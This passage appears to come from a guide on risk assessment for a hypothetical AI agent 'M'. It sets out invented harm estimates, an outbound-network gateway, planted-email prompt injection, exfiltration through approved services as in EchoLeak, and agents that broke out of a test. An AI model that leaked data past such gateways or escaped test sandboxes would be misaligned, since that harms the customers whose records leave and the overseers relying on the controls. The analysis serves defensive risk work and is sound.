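Four teams on each side would have been too few, because with 16 networks against 18, the interval would extend to about 2.2, which would not rule out a doubling. These intervals assume that break-ins are independent, so they would be wider if some teams were much better than others.

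The developer gives up coverage to gain precision. A result of 1.1 would not show how much M helps beginners, who might gain much more from it than professionals do. M's document has no column for beginners who attack networks, and a fuller version should include one. Whoever rewrites the worry should keep a list of the meanings that the final sentence no longer covers, or the organisation may come to believe it has tested the original worry.

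Specifying the exact software on every machine would also make the test easier to repeat, but the claim would then cover only one network. The test should be specific enough for two people to agree on the result, without being so narrow that the result no longer matters next month.

### Where the pathways meet

Outbound network access appears in three of M's four columns, under different names. An intruder needs it to reach his target, a hijacker needs it to get the records out, and a stuck agent needs it to reach somebody else's system. Restricting outbound access therefore limits all three threats. The figures in this table are invented, like the other figures in this example.

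| Pathway | High estimate with the gateway | Without it | What the gateway stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | 13 deaths | 13 deaths | Almost nothing |
| Cyberattack | $30 million | $90 million | Attack traffic from M's code |
| Data theft | $42 million | $600 million | Records sent to unapproved addresses |
| Unauthorised action | $11 million | $41 million | Logins to most outside systems |

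The three money pathways total $83 million with the gateway and about $730 million without it. A developer that judged the gateway one column at a time would undervalue it, particularly if a different team owned each column and had to justify the gateway's cost on its own.

The gateway helps least against the intruder, who can copy M's commands and run them on his own computer. This slows him down, because he is back to using M as a chat model. He may also use the browser, which the gateway leaves open until a session has read company data.

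Because three columns depend on the gateway, one badly written rule can make all three estimates wrong. M's document includes some measures that would still work if the gateway failed, such as limiting which records M can open for a given task. The developer should test these with the gateway switched off to see how well they work alone.

Customers will also dislike this restriction, because programmers expect to download software components and researchers want to search the web after reading an internal memo. The developer can put a software library on the approved list, but many such libraries also accept uploads, and a hijacked agent could publish the payroll there, so the gateway needs to allow downloads from the library and block uploads to it.

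M has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, but other combinations of tools are also worth testing. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. M can run code, and only the gateway limits what that code can contact, so M would come close to this combination if the gateway's approved list grew too long.

Pathways also meet when one produces what another needs to start. Suppose one theft in ten includes a working password for another company's systems. At the high estimate of 14 thefts a year, thieves could start 1.4 further break-ins, which would cost about $4 million if they all succeeded. That is small next to the other figures, but these thieves skip the step where most intrusions fail. They also no longer need M, so the safeguards in M's cyberattack column don't apply to them, and M's developer can act only through those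 in the data theft column.

One theft can also lead to others. An intruder inside a supplier's mail system can send planted text from the supplier's real address, and a rule that M should trust only known senders would let it through. If each theft leads on average to *r* further thefts, and *r* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original number. For example, 14 thefts become 17.5 if *r* is 0.2 and 28 if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or above, the attack keeps spreading, like a computer worm, until it runs out of victims or somebody stops it.

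The entry for the first harm should name the second, but only one of the two entries should count the loss. Otherwise the same stolen password raises both harms in the ranking.

### Checking the draft

Would M's draft have led someone to look for the failures in the real cases? The answers are mixed.

| Failure | What in the draft would have prompted a search |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on contractor platforms for eleven months | The assumption that classifiers run on every route, with a weekly check |
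| The espionage group split its attack into harmless-looking jobs | Monitoring across whole accounts |
| EchoLeak could send data out through an approved Microsoft service | Nothing |
| OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that ran with fewer safeguards | Only the exclusion, which calls for another document |

EchoLeak shows a fault in the draft. The gateway permits every site on the approved list, but the leak test doesn't check whether one of those sites would pass data on. The test should read "1,000 attempts to send out fake records, including through approved sites that contact other addresses". For the Hugging Face incident, the draft does state that it doesn't cover the developer's own tests, but that statement would have protected nobody unless someone had also written the separate document covering them.

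Passing this check is weak evidence, since anyone who has read about the contractor platforms will remember to write "every route". A fairer test is to compare the draft, a few months later, with incidents that nobody knew about when it was written. An outside reader can find some of the gaps sooner. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it finds that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

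Each safeguard should be listed with the step it stops, as in M's table, where the step appears in brackets. This makes weak safeguards easy to spot. "The usage policy forbids attacks" would fail, because a policy doesn't stop a person who is willing to lie. The policy might support closing an account, but then the account closure is the safeguard. OpenAI notes that ending an agent's task may leave its access tokens valid, while cancelling a credential doesn't halt work already under way. If M's developer lists "staff can stop the agent", staff need to be able to end the task and cancel its credentials.

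Fixing the gateway could change the ranking. If the developer fixes it and none of the 1,000 test leaks gets out, the true leak rate is probably below 0.37 percent. The high estimate for data theft then falls from $42 million to about $2 million, which moves data theft from first place to last. If a single leak gets out, the high estimate is about $3.3 million. That is just within a factor of ten of the estimate for cyberattack, so the two still tie, and data theft stays first because it has fewer steps.

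One leak in a thousand shouldn't matter that much, so readers should pay more attention to which pathways tie than to their exact order. The calculation does show that the leak test is worth running early, because it requires few resources and its result could change the developer's priorities more than any other in the document.

The biological estimate is more fragile because the 13 percent limit on production comes from mid-2025 models, and M is newer. If the developer decides that the trial doesn't apply to M, its own rule for untested steps sets the probability to 1, and the high estimate rises from 13 expected deaths a year to 100. The pathway would still be the only one on its list, but the case for better classifiers would be much stronger.

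### What a short document loses

M's document gives the result of the planted-email test in six words, so a reader can't tell who wrote the emails, how hard they tried, or whether M recognised the test. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office that kind of detail. They must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They must also set out their safety margins, their reasons for going ahead, any available outside reviews, and how they expect to develop the model over the next six months.

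A short document also hides uncertainty. Anthropic had room to explain why it raised its misalignment rating in August, but M's document would show only the changed number.

Readers can easily miss things in long documents. Anthropic's February report put its remark about incomplete screening for weapons work in an appendix on sabotage. The August report is so long that a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains only its misalignment part. M's document states near the start that classifiers run on every route, so an engineer who knows this is false has a fair chance of noticing the claim.

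Regulators and outside reviewers need the long version to decide whether to believe the developer, and the developer's own safety staff need it to repeat the tests on the next model. The short version suits people who must act on it: the manager who wants to add a connector, the executive who approves the release, and the engineer who responds to alerts. M's developer needs both, and each figure in the short version should cite the page of the long version that supports it. If the two disagree, the developer should correct the short version the same day, since more people will be relying on it.

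The short version is usually enough for a customer that only buys access to M. The customer should keep the columns on data theft and unauthorised action, replace the developer's estimates with figures for its own mailboxes and accounts, and rerun the leak test on a copy of its own systems. It can drop the biological column because it cannot test the classifiers. It should keep the starting point from the cyberattack column, since the stolen account could be its own.
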